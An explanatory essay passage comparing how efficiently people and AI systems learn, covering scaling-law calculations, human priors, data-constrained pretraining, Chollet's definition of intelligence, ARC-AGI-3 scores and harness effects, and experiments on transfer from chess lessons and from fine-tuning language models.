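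The calculation assumes that the model started with the best split between parameters and data. Developers often train smaller models for longer because they are cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the Chinchilla recommendation. A model with a hundredth of the recommended parameters for its data has a much larger parameter term, and removing that term would cut the data needed by a factor of about 300, or 150 with Epoch's exponents. Patel's argument is therefore weaker for small models, including those in cars, since Tesla's current in-car computer has only 16 gigabytes of memory. His assumption is reasonable for the largest models if his guess about their size is right, because 100 trillion tokens for 5 trillion parameters is 20 tokens per parameter.

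The formula also adds the two terms independently, so extra parameters help equally whether data is scarce or plentiful. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this fits poorly when a model trains repeatedly on a small body of text. In their experiments, the penalty for limited data grew with model size. Extra parameters then help less when data is scarce, so the real saving may be smaller than 8.5 times.

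The law is also hard to apply to people. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues found that language models already predicted the next token better than people did. People never reach the loss at which the law compares models, however many words they hear. The calculation does show that size alone would not close a gap of this kind for models trained with current methods, but it does not rule out that a better training method could.

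### What people bring to a new task

Many objections to Patel's comparison start from the fact that people don't begin with a blank mind. Evolution tested nervous system designs over hundreds of millions of years, which one could regard as a very long pre-training. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store the result. He puts its size at 3 gigabytes, but its 3 billion letters need only two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total, and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. The parameters of the largest models take up terabytes.

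That is a good argument against inherited knowledge on the scale of a trained model, but it doesn't rule out a good inductive bias, because a short description can specify a learning method that needs much less data. Patel accepts this and suggests that evolution found the settings of the learning process and the quantities it optimizes, while each person still does the equivalent of parameter training during their lifetime.

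He adds that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each further skill, even after pre-training. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading criteria. However, he infers this from job advertisements and the income of the firms that supply the experts. This evidence shows what companies find worth buying, which may be far more than the minimum a model needs.

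An experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) shows how much people depend on what they already know. Participants played a simple video game with platforms, ladders, spikes and a key. The researchers then disguised the objects, for example by turning them into plain blocks or filling the background with misleading textures. When they hid the main visual cues together, the time people needed to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. Most of the disguises hardly affected a reinforcement learning agent, tested on a smaller game, because it had no prior knowledge of the objects. The experiment doesn't separate inherited from learned knowledge, but people must have learned some of what they used, such as the fact that keys open doors.

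Much of that knowledge comes through the senses, and a count of words leaves it out. Patel estimates that sensory experience would bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. On his figures, that alone would shrink the gap to about a thousand-fold (100 trillion tokens against 100 billion). A calculation in bits reverses the gap. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. A child is awake for 200 million seconds before the age of 12, so with a small allowance for the second eye, the child receives about 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A collection of 40 trillion tokens contains about 1.6 × 10^14 bits if each token carries four, so the child has received 15 times as much information, though much of it is repetitive.

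Patel answers that people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. He adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. The evidence from blind people strongly suggests that people do not need the huge flow of visual data. It doesn't show that they could do without sensory experience altogether, since a blind child still touches, hears and moves, and learns from the effects of its own actions.

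### Learning from examples in the prompt

A pre-trained language model can learn from very few examples when they appear in its prompt, the text it receives as input. For example, a user might invent a chess piece, describe two of its moves, and ask where it can go next. The model's network computes features of the two examples and uses them to predict the answer. Its parameters don't change, so what it has learned lasts only as long as the examples remain in its input. Current models often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming library correctly after reading its documentation once.

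Sceptics suspect that the examples only help the model find something it already learned in training. They used to cite the ARC puzzles, which require a solver to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and were very hard for language models. That argument weakened in July 2026, when ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the original kind of puzzle. Developers may have trained their models on many similar puzzles, though, so the score doesn't show how unfamiliar the rules were. The network that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on the output of random programs is better evidence that a network can infer a rule from its input, because nobody had written those rules down for it to find.

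A model needs trillions of tokens before it can learn in this way, but a person also needs years of experience before learning to drive in 20 hours. Both can look very efficient or very inefficient, depending on whether the earlier experience is counted. The fairest comparison would give a general learner about 16 years of varied video, games and books, and then 20 hours behind the wheel. No existing system is known to pass such a test. It is unclear how much of that is due to the learning method, because nobody seems to have tried the test with a model as large as the brain. Such a model would also be too big for a car's computer.

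### Choosing what to learn from

A child can choose some of what she learns from by asking a question, picking up an object that puzzles her or repeating a step she got wrong, while a language model in pre-training learns from whatever text it is given. In some tasks, being able to choose greatly reduces the experience needed. Suppose a liquid boils at an unknown temperature between 0 and 100 degrees, and each test shows only whether it boils at one temperature. A learner who always tests the middle of the remaining range needs seven tests to find the boiling point to within one degree. A learner who tests random temperatures needs about 200 to reach the same precision on average.

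In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, but Patel points out that a common method has it attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. One reason may be that a grade of "pass" or "fail", like the result of a chess game, gives little information about the steps that led to it, while a teacher can explain the mistake. The choice of experience and the richness of the feedback probably each account for part of the gap, but no experiment in this debate has measured either.

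### Sutskever's argument from mathematics and programming

Sutskever goes beyond Patel's word count and says that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", by which he means that people need fewer examples and less explicit reward, and are much more robust. He grants that evolution may explain much of this for seeing and moving, because our ancestors depended on both for hundreds of millions of years. He suggests that five-year-olds already recognise cars well enough to drive, although they have seen little of the world. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us in the same way. If people also learn these quickly and reliably, he argues, they probably have a better general way of learning rather than a complicated store of inherited knowledge.

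Inherited knowledge could help people learn programming, even though programming is too young for evolution to have adapted anyone to it. People may learn it with abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as planning, estimating quantities and following instructions. People also designed mathematical notation and programming languages for themselves, and tended to keep the forms they could learn.

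The other premise is that people learn these subjects well. Sutskever accepts that models already outperform the average person at language, mathematics and coding, and his claim is only about how they learn. People clearly learn from far fewer worked problems. It is less clear that they become reliable, since many adults still struggle with fractions after ten years of school mathematics, and those who become programmers are not a random sample of the population.

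Even if both premises hold, people who are born with a better way of learning have still inherited it. The argument therefore supports a general inductive bias over a collection of specific ones, which is close to what Patel concluded from the size of the genome. It doesn't settle whether a computer could use that bias with little compute. Sutskever says human neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would make the bias harder to reproduce. He also says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them, so nobody else can test them.

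### Two hours of Atari

The best way to test such claims is to limit the data and measure how well a machine performs. The Atari 100k benchmark allows an agent only 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games, or about two hours of play per game. The human scores used for comparison come from testers who also practised each game for about two hours.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. It also re-examines old experience as its predictions improve, so it can learn from the same action many times. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. The mean overstates its success because a few very high scores pull it up. It beat the human in 15 of the 26 games.

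The program scored 62,000 in Asterix, where points come quickly, compared with 8,500 for people. In Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before earning points, it scored 100, compared with about 70,000 for people. People still beat every program in the comparison in nine games, most of which require exploration or patience. This fits what Dubey and colleagues found, since a person who recognises doors and clues knows where to look. With equal practice, a machine that begins with no knowledge of the world can therefore learn many simple games as efficiently as people can, but it needs far more computation per action than ordinary trial-and-error methods.

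### Language models on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, limits its main entries to 100 million words of training text, about as many words as a child encounters by age 13. On the challenge's own tests, which focus on grammar and language understanding, the first round's winners outperformed some models trained on trillions of words. Learning grammar evidently doesn't require that much text, although learning broad factual knowledge may. Many teams tried to imitate childhood by ordering the text from easy to hard, but this helped little.

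Researchers have since asked how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text if computing power is unlimited. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens. Repeating the text and enlarging the model, the usual remedies, soon caused overfitting, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Larger models did better again once the researchers strengthened weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, to as much as about 30 times the usual setting. Averaging the predictions of an ensemble of separately trained models helped even more.

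They measured the gain as the amount of data the usual method would need to reach the same loss, divided by the amount they used. Their best single model was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the usual method, and an ensemble of five was 3.75 times as efficient. They also extrapolated to a single infinitely large model, which gave 2.29 times, and to an ensemble of infinitely many such models, which gave 5.17 times.

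In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.8 billion parameters under a stricter limit of 100 million tokens. They saved a copy of the model after every second pass through the text, and trained each new copy partly on the predictions of the one before. They then combined the copies, using a small separate set of text to decide how much weight to give each. Xu and colleagues tried a simpler change, hiding random words in the input during some of the training.

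| Method | Tokens available | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model, stronger weight decay (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 2.09 |
| The same, with an ensemble of five (Kim and colleagues) | 200 million | 3.75 |
| Hidden words, added to strong weight decay (Xu and colleagues) | 200–400 million | about 1.3 |
| Ensemble of eight, 256 passes in total (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | about 10 |
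| Linked copies, 960 passes in total (Mandal and colleagues) | 100 million | about 12.9 |

The gains can't be multiplied together because they were measured from different starting points. Hiding words, for example, improved on a model that already had strong weight decay. Most of the 12.9 doesn't come from linking the copies, since an ordinary ensemble already reached ten. The 12.9 is more than the Chinchilla law allows for size alone, but it would still leave a gap of thousands if it carried over to the largest models. The combined copies answered 49% of the questions correctly in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles. Guessing gives about 25%.

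It is uncertain whether such gains carry over. Kim and colleagues tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect their improvement to persist beyond that, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated or paraphrased text becomes less useful as models and datasets grow. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also reports that getting the best result from a fixed dataset can take so many sequential training steps that training could not meet a deadline even with more processors. Its largest experiments used 3 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models train on.

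Another approach is to train a model on artificial data before training it on language, so that it learns useful skills first. Lee and colleagues (2026) used grids of coloured cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours, under a rule that differs between grids. To predict a grid's next state, the model has to infer the rule from earlier states. They reported that this training later reduced the model's uncertainty about the next word by up to about 6%, and that the grids worked better than ordinary text as preparation.

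In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of this gain, but found that it depended on how the network's random starting values were set. With better starting values, the model without the preparation caught up. When the artificial data was added to the normal training, it still helped models with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those with a billion. When both methods used the same amount of computing, the artificial data never did better, even compared with rereading the same 100 million tokens. The models also lost what they had learned from the artificial data once they trained on language.

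Kim and colleagues reduced the data needed most when they started with a pre-trained model, which is also the case closest to an educated adult learning something new. They trained eight copies of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, making several passes over it. Together the copies averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained in the usual way on 73 billion tokens of the same material. But 4 billion tokens is about 20 times as much as everything Patel's young adult has heard or read, and the eight copies solved only 23.5% of the competition problems in the hardest test.

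## Having a skill and being able to acquire new ones

A skill is competence at one task, such as chess, while an ability helps in acquiring or exercising many skills. Training on chess games makes a network better at chess, and training on mathematical text makes a language model better at mathematics, but neither result shows how well the learner would handle a task it wasn't trained for.

A system can be very skilled at one task without being able to learn a new one. Stockfish would win every chess game against a girl who took up chess last month and already beats most of her classmates. But if someone explained antichess, where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, the girl would understand the rules within a minute and play sensibly after a few games. Stockfish would go on protecting its queen until a programmer changed it, which is how Fairy-Stockfish came to play chess variants.

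A person's skill is good evidence of a broader ability to learn. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have an ability to learn that they could also use for other things. The same inference fails for machines. In 1973, the computer scientist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities that chess involves. Researchers hoped to learn about all of these by building a champion program, but by the time Deep Blue beat Kasparov, they had learned little beyond how to build a chess program.

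### Chollet's levels of generalization

Chollet grades generalization by how far new situations differ from earlier ones. The table gives his examples alongside counterparts from board games.

| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's example | Counterpart in games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of generalization | Only cases that involve no uncertainty | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possibility | A complete table of chess positions |
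| Local generalization | New cases from a known source, after many examples | A network that tells new pictures of cats from new pictures of dogs | A network that judges new positions from ordinary games |
| Broad generalization | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its designers did not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen | A program that picks up any board game without help |
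| Extreme generalization | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People | A person who learns chess and later learns to run a company |

In 2019, François Chollet thought that even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalization. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beaten top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

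A situation can be new to a system but not to its developers. Suppose developers know that a test will consist of puzzles about rotating shapes and write a routine for rotating shapes. Their program will solve puzzles it has never encountered, because its developers anticipated that kind of puzzle. Chollet calls this system-centric generalization, because it counts only what the system itself has encountered. Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered.

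Shannon's chess engine learned nothing itself, but if we count Shannon and the engine as one system, that system learned from experience of chess. It also generalizes in the developer-aware sense, because its formula works in positions that neither Shannon nor the engine had seen. Chollet applies the same reasoning to people, treating evolution as the developer. Our ancestors never encountered a piano or an algebra problem, so a person who masters either also generalizes in this sense.

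### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills

Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill to almost any level by writing their own knowledge into it or giving it more training data. For example, a nearest-neighbour table could win any video game if someone recorded the right action for a dense enough sample of situations. Adding recordings would improve the table's skill but not its ability to generalize beyond them.

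He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. In simplified form, his formula is

intelligence = average over tasks in the scope of [ skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

The full version also weights each task by its value and averages over the different courses of training a learner might receive.

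The scope is the set of tasks that matter for the comparison. Chollet chooses tasks within human experience and acknowledges that the choice of scope is subjective. The remaining terms use Kolmogorov complexity. For example, the shortest program that plays some new board game at the required level might be 1,000 bits long.

Priors are the share of those 1,000 bits that the learner has before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during practice, divided by the same 1,000 bits. Information the learner has already absorbed doesn't count again, but information it received and failed to absorb does. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that someone would still lack if they had the learner's starting knowledge and the shortest program that plays the training games perfectly. It is zero if practice covers everything that comes up later, and close to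 one if the later games require something very different.

Suppose two learners both come to win 80% of their games against the same opponent, which gives each a skill of 0.8. Both start with 200 of the 1,000 bits, so their priors are 0.2, and both face a generalization difficulty of 0.5. The first learns each lesson the first time and needs 800 bits of experience, while the second needs many repetitions and 9,800 bits.

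first learner: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4

second learner: 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.2 + 9.8) = 0.04

Their final skill is identical, but the first learner is ten times as intelligent by this measure. If developers wrote all 1,000 bits into a third system, it would play just as well without any practice. It would have nothing left to generalize, so its generalization difficulty and its score would both be zero. Stockfish is close to this case, since people wrote most of it and then trained its evaluation only for chess.

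Chollet also separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces. A trained AlphaZero network that plays chess is a skill program and can't play Go. The training procedure is the learning system. It can produce a strong network for either game, so it is reasonable to call the procedure "general" but wrong to call any one of its networks that.

Chollet presents this as one possible definition of intelligence. It leaves out computing time and energy, for example, so a learner that calculated for a year between moves would score no lower for it. It also compares learners over a chosen scope, and a different scope could reverse their ranking.

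### Generality as a matter of degree

The AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a similar distinction in *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), based on how a system comes to do a task well. In the task-based approach, developers design or train a system specifically for each task. In the generalization-based approach, a system can do new tasks with little or no training on them because of what it learned elsewhere. Ngo compares the task-based approach to electricity, which has a huge number of uses, but someone has to design each lamp and motor. He argues that the task-based approach will work less well for jobs such as running a company, because a system can't practice being a chief executive for thousands of careers.

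A collection of a thousand specialised programs might match a person on every task anyone has thought of so far, but somebody would still have to build another program for each new task. On If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares therefore advise asking how much a system learns rather than how much it knows. People can build skyscrapers and moon rockets, which their distant ancestors never needed to do, so the knowledge can't be in their genes and must have been learned.

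This advice is harder to apply to a language model than to Deep Blue. A model that answers questions about antichess may know the game from its training data or may be working it out on the spot. A tester has to give it something unfamiliar and see whether it improves. Even then, part of the improvement may come from what it already knew.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue could play only chess. A variant of the algorithm behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke previous records in chess and did very well at Atari games, but it couldn't fetch milk from a shop. They concede that nobody has a mature formal theory of generality, because they know of no good way to quantify how varied and difficult a range of environments is.

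People are not at the top of an absolute scale either. Chollet reviewed studies of route planning and found that people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a small number of points. When they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. The two problems look similar, but only the first resembles anything our ancestors had to do.

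Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person tends to do well at running, swimming and climbing, and even at sports that played no part in human evolution, but would die immediately on Venus. He concludes that "general" has meaning only relative to a range of tasks, and that human tasks are the only range we can currently use for a test.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he co-founded, now runs the series. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, the main restriction is that the tasks require only "core knowledge" that people have from birth or acquire very early. This includes expecting objects to persist, expecting some of them to pursue goals, and understanding small numbers and simple geometry. The tasks contain no words, and chess would be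 unsuitable because some people have practised it.

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles built from pairs of coloured grids. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains green lines, some of which form closed loops. The second grid is the same except that the inside of every loop is yellow. The solver gets a new grid and has to produce the correct result cell by cell. Each task has its own rule, so solving one does not reveal the rule for the next.

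*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) kept this format but made the rules harder. For example, a grid might contain a key showing a red shape with one hole and a blue shape with two. The solver has to recognise the key as an instruction and colour every other shape according to its number of holes. When ARC Prize (2025) launched this version, language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems only a few percent.

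ARC Prize says that people can solve every task, but this doesn't mean that most people can. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 test, scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task and at least two solved it, so a task that only two people in ten can solve would qualify.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. In one, the player moves through a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player has to extend, shorten and rotate mechanical parts in the right order. An agent must find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan. It scores higher on a level if it completes it in few actions, so the score reflects both whether the agent succeeded and how much experience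 it needed.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

The leading models could hardly play these games at first. The website Noqta lists Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.37% as the best score at release, and ARC Prize's revised paper raised the best figure to 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.8 later scored 1.5%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

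The two scores come from different harnesses, which are the software that passes the game state to the model and sends its actions back. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that a company built for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the private reasoning from earlier moves, which ARC Prize can't read, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

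| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already argued in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that ARC Prize's harness was holding its models back because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame in these games has 64 × 64 cells, so at one character per cell, that limit allows at most about 40 frames. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on this scale, so a score well below 100%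 can still be close to human performance.

What a model learns during a game, like what it learns from examples in a prompt, lasts only as long as it stays in the input. In the Standard harness, Astra often had to work out again things it had understood a few moves earlier. The girl learning antichess would also improve slowly if, after every move, she forgot everything except what she had written on a card.

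The Provider Adapter restores this memory using general features that OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products. These features contain nothing about mazes or patrols, so the inferences about each game must come from the model, while the harness determines how many of them are kept until the next move. The 99.9% figure is therefore probably the better estimate of what Astra can learn when it remembers its own work. The 62.7% figure is more useful for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and ARC Prize believes that a truly general system should also succeed under the standard conditions.

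One row of the table complicates this explanation. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the Adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. With reasoning off, Astra should have little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain probably comes from keeping a fuller record of the game. In the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Perhaps it put more of its thinking into notes, which the harness kept, but ARC Prize did not test this.

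A harness can also contribute the solution itself. In April, ARC Prize built a "Human Intelligence Harness" containing as much human insight as possible. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the harness's score on the public games as 95.3%, at a time when the best models scored under 1% in official tests. In that case, people who had studied the games did most of the generalizing, and developer-aware measurement should exclude their contribution. The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, have since claimed 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with their own harness. This claim is weak evidence about the model without an independent check of how much the harness contributes.

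Astra also learned from few actions. About 500 members of the public had tried the games before the release, and ARC Prize's human baseline was the median number of actions among those who completed a level. With maximum reasoning in the Adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games.

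In another experiment, Astra could write and run its own code. In the maze game, it wrote one program for finding routes, another for combat and a third for predicting patrols, and checked their predictions against what happened. These are skill programs in Chollet's sense, and Astra was the system that produced them. Human testers had no such tools, so this experiment does not compare them fairly with Astra.

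### Objections to the tests

Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that solves a task, and even an approximation would require knowing what a model had learned before the test. ARC Prize tries to avoid the problem by using tasks that need only core knowledge, but a solver may still know more than the tasks require. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test, and a model that has read many descriptions of video games may well have such priors.

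The number of actions isn't enough to determine this, because it measures only experience. In the earlier example, a learner that started with 900 of the 1,000 bits would need 100 more, an eighth of what the first learner needed. But its priors and experience would still add up to 1. Since at most 100 bits were missing at the start, its generalization difficulty would be at most 0.1, and its score at most 0.08 instead of 0.4. Astra's impressive efficiency on new games might reflect rich priors, fast learning or both. The same is true of the human testers' efficiency, since most of them have probably played some video games.

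Another objection is that developers can train for the puzzles. Keeping the official games secret prevents a model from memorizing their solutions, but developers can still train it on similar games. The winning entries in ARC Prize's 2025 competition were trained on artificial puzzles and also adjusted their parameters on the examples within each test task. In late 2025, ARC Prize noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' standard colours in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only numbers and no mention of the test, so the model had evidently seen many such puzzles.

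Whether Astra's result shows broad or local generalization therefore depends on its training. If OpenAI did not train Astra on games of this kind, learning them without instructions is a good example of broad generalization. If Astra practised on thousands of similar games, the result is closer to local generalization, like a chess network's success in new positions. OpenAI has not published enough about the training data for outsiders to tell which is the case.

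The low AI scores at each launch are also less informative than they look, because ARC Prize deliberately chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI. Tasks chosen the opposite way could make people look just as incapable. A new version of the test is good at finding a particular weakness, but the size of the gap between people and AI partly reflects the choice of tasks.

Human testers see the puzzles as coloured pictures, while the models receive each frame as text. Most people would struggle to notice a moving patrol in 64 rows of digits, so some people suspect that the puzzles test vision more than learning. The format may have been the main obstacle for weaker models, but it can't have been for GPT-5.6 Sol or Astra. While still receiving frames as text, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score and Astra came close to 100%.

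A more basic doubt is whether there is any general ability to measure. People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and psychologists infer from this a common factor of general ability, which they call g. But in 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that such correlations can arise without a single underlying ability. If every test draws on many small, independent capacities, any two tests will share some of them, so their results will be correlated.

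The same could be true of Astra. It may have learned thousands of small routines for tracking objects, finding routes and counting, and succeed at a new game by combining them. This would still differ from Ngo's collection of specialised programs, because nobody has to assemble the routines for each game. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's launch prompted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to suggest that people may one day date the arrival of artificial general intelligence to about this time. ARC Prize made no such claim and pointed out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world.

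A large stock of routines and a more general capacity to learn would produce different results only on tasks that require routines missing from the stock. ARC-AGI can't easily include such tasks, because it uses only ideas that every test taker should already have. The girl who learned antichess similarly had an easier task, since she already knew how the pieces moved and only the goal was new.

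## Whether learning one skill improves others

The girl could play antichess after a few games because she already played chess. This is an example of transfer, the effect that learning one task has on performing another. Psychologists call it near transfer when the tasks are closely related, like chess and antichess, and far transfer when they have little in common, like chess and arithmetic. Transfer can also be negative. The girl learned to protect her queen in chess, and that habit may make her lose her first few games of antichess.

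### Measuring transfer

To find out whether chess helps children with mathematics, researchers can test them before and after a year of chess lessons and compare their improvement with that of a control group that doesn't learn chess. The comparison is needed because children get better at mathematics over a school year anyway. A passive control group carries on with ordinary lessons. An active control group spends the same amount of time on another new activity, such as checkers, so like the chess group it has an enthusiastic instructor, a change from routine and the hope that the lessons will help. Any of these can raise test scores for a while, whatever the lessons teach.

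Suppose three large groups of children each average 50 points on a mathematics test in September. In June, the children who learned chess average 58, those who learned checkers average 57, and those who had only ordinary lessons average 55.

effect against the passive control = (58 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 3 points

effect against the active control = (58 − 50) − (57 − 50) = 1 point

The chess group improved by 8 points, but 5 of them came from ordinary schooling and 2 from something checkers also provides, which leaves 1 point specific to chess. An active control such as checkers can also hide a real benefit of chess, since it might teach some of the same thinking.

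To compare experiments that use different tests, researchers usually divide such effects by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the standard deviation here is 10 points, the effect of chess is 0.3 standard deviations against the passive control and 0.1 against the active one.

### Chess lessons in schools

The experimental study of transfer goes back to *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (Thorndike and Woodworth, 1901). In one experiment, people practised marking every word that contained both an *e* and an *s*, and took tests on marking other words before and after the practice. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice spreads only where two tasks share identical elements, and that it can even harm a similar skill. This became known as the common-elements theory, which predicts that transfer is frequent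 between similar tasks (near transfer) and rare between dissimilar ones (far transfer). For example, chess and antichess share a board, pieces and moves, while chess and school mathematics share little beyond simple geometry and the arithmetic of piece values.

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, according to a review that Sala and Gobet (2017) cite in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*. But this doesn't show that chess made them cleverer, because clever people may be more likely to take up chess and stay with it.

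Experiments can separate the two explanations. In *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?* (2016), Sala and Gobet pooled the experiments on chess lessons and found an average benefit of 0.34 standard deviations, and 0.38 for mathematics alone. Most of these experiments had only a passive control group, though, and none combined tests before and after the lessons, full random assignment and both kinds of control. The one chess experiment with an active control group found an effect of 0.10. Music lessons and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, have had more experiments of both kinds:

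| Training and what the tests measured | Effect against passive controls | Effect against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music lessons, on other abilities and school subjects | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Memory exercises, on other abilities and school subjects | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Memory exercises, on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Far transfer almost disappears when the control group also does something new. Near transfer (last row) hardly changes, so the stricter comparison doesn't remove every effect.

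Sala and Gobet then ran chess experiments with both kinds of control group. In *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* (2017), they gave 233 Italian schoolchildren six mathematics problems before and after chess or checkers lessons. The average number of correct answers rose from 1.75 to 1.81 among children who had 25 hours of chess, from 1.28 to 1.60 among those who had checkers, and from 1.41 to 1.87 among those who had neither. The chess group improved least, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

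In a smaller experiment, chess or Go lessons replaced 15 hours of mathematics and science. The chess class gained 0.37 correct answers, the Go class lost 0.19, and the class that kept its ordinary lessons gained 0.87. Each group was a single class, so the differences could be due to the teachers as easily as to the games. Still, chess lessons take time that children could spend on mathematics itself.

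The largest test, described in the Education Endowment Foundation's *Chess in Primary Schools*, was a randomized trial with 4,009 pupils in 100 schools in England. Experienced players gave nine- and ten-year-olds 30 hours of chess lessons, usually in place of music or sport, and the researchers looked at their results a year after the lessons ended. *Does Teaching Children How to Play Cognitively Demanding Games Improve Their Educational Attainment?* (Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues, 2018) found no evidence of any effect on mathematics, reading or science. The control group was passive, which should have made a positive result more likely. But the trial could have missed a benefit that faded within a year.

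These results fit what Chase and Simon found about chess memory. If a master's strength depends largely on recognising familiar groups of pieces, most of what she has learned is useless in arithmetic, which has no such groups. Her knowledge doesn't transfer fully within chess either, since players do worse in positions from openings they don't specialise in. Nobody has randomly assigned children to ten years of serious chess, so we have no experimental evidence of its effects. But expert knowledge tends to become more specialised with practice, so there is little reason to expect far transfer to appear later.

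### Copying solutions and finding them

Transfer is easier to study in language models than in children. Researchers can train copies of the same model differently and compare the results. Children who choose to learn chess may already be more able than those who don't, which makes it harder to tell whether chess improved their other skills.

These experiments mostly use two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce written solutions token by token, while in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, using tasks whose rules they could change. They trained a version of Meta's Llama that reads text and pictures.

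One task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each exactly once. During training, a jack, queen or king counted as 10. With a jack, an ace, a 2 and a 3, one solution was 10 × 2 + 3 + 1. In the test, the prompt gave the jack a value of 11, so the model had to find a solution such as 11 × 2 + 3 − 1. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model trained with compass directions, such as "north", and then had to use relative ones, such as "left".

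| Task under the new rule | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, hands solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game in pictures, hands solved | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
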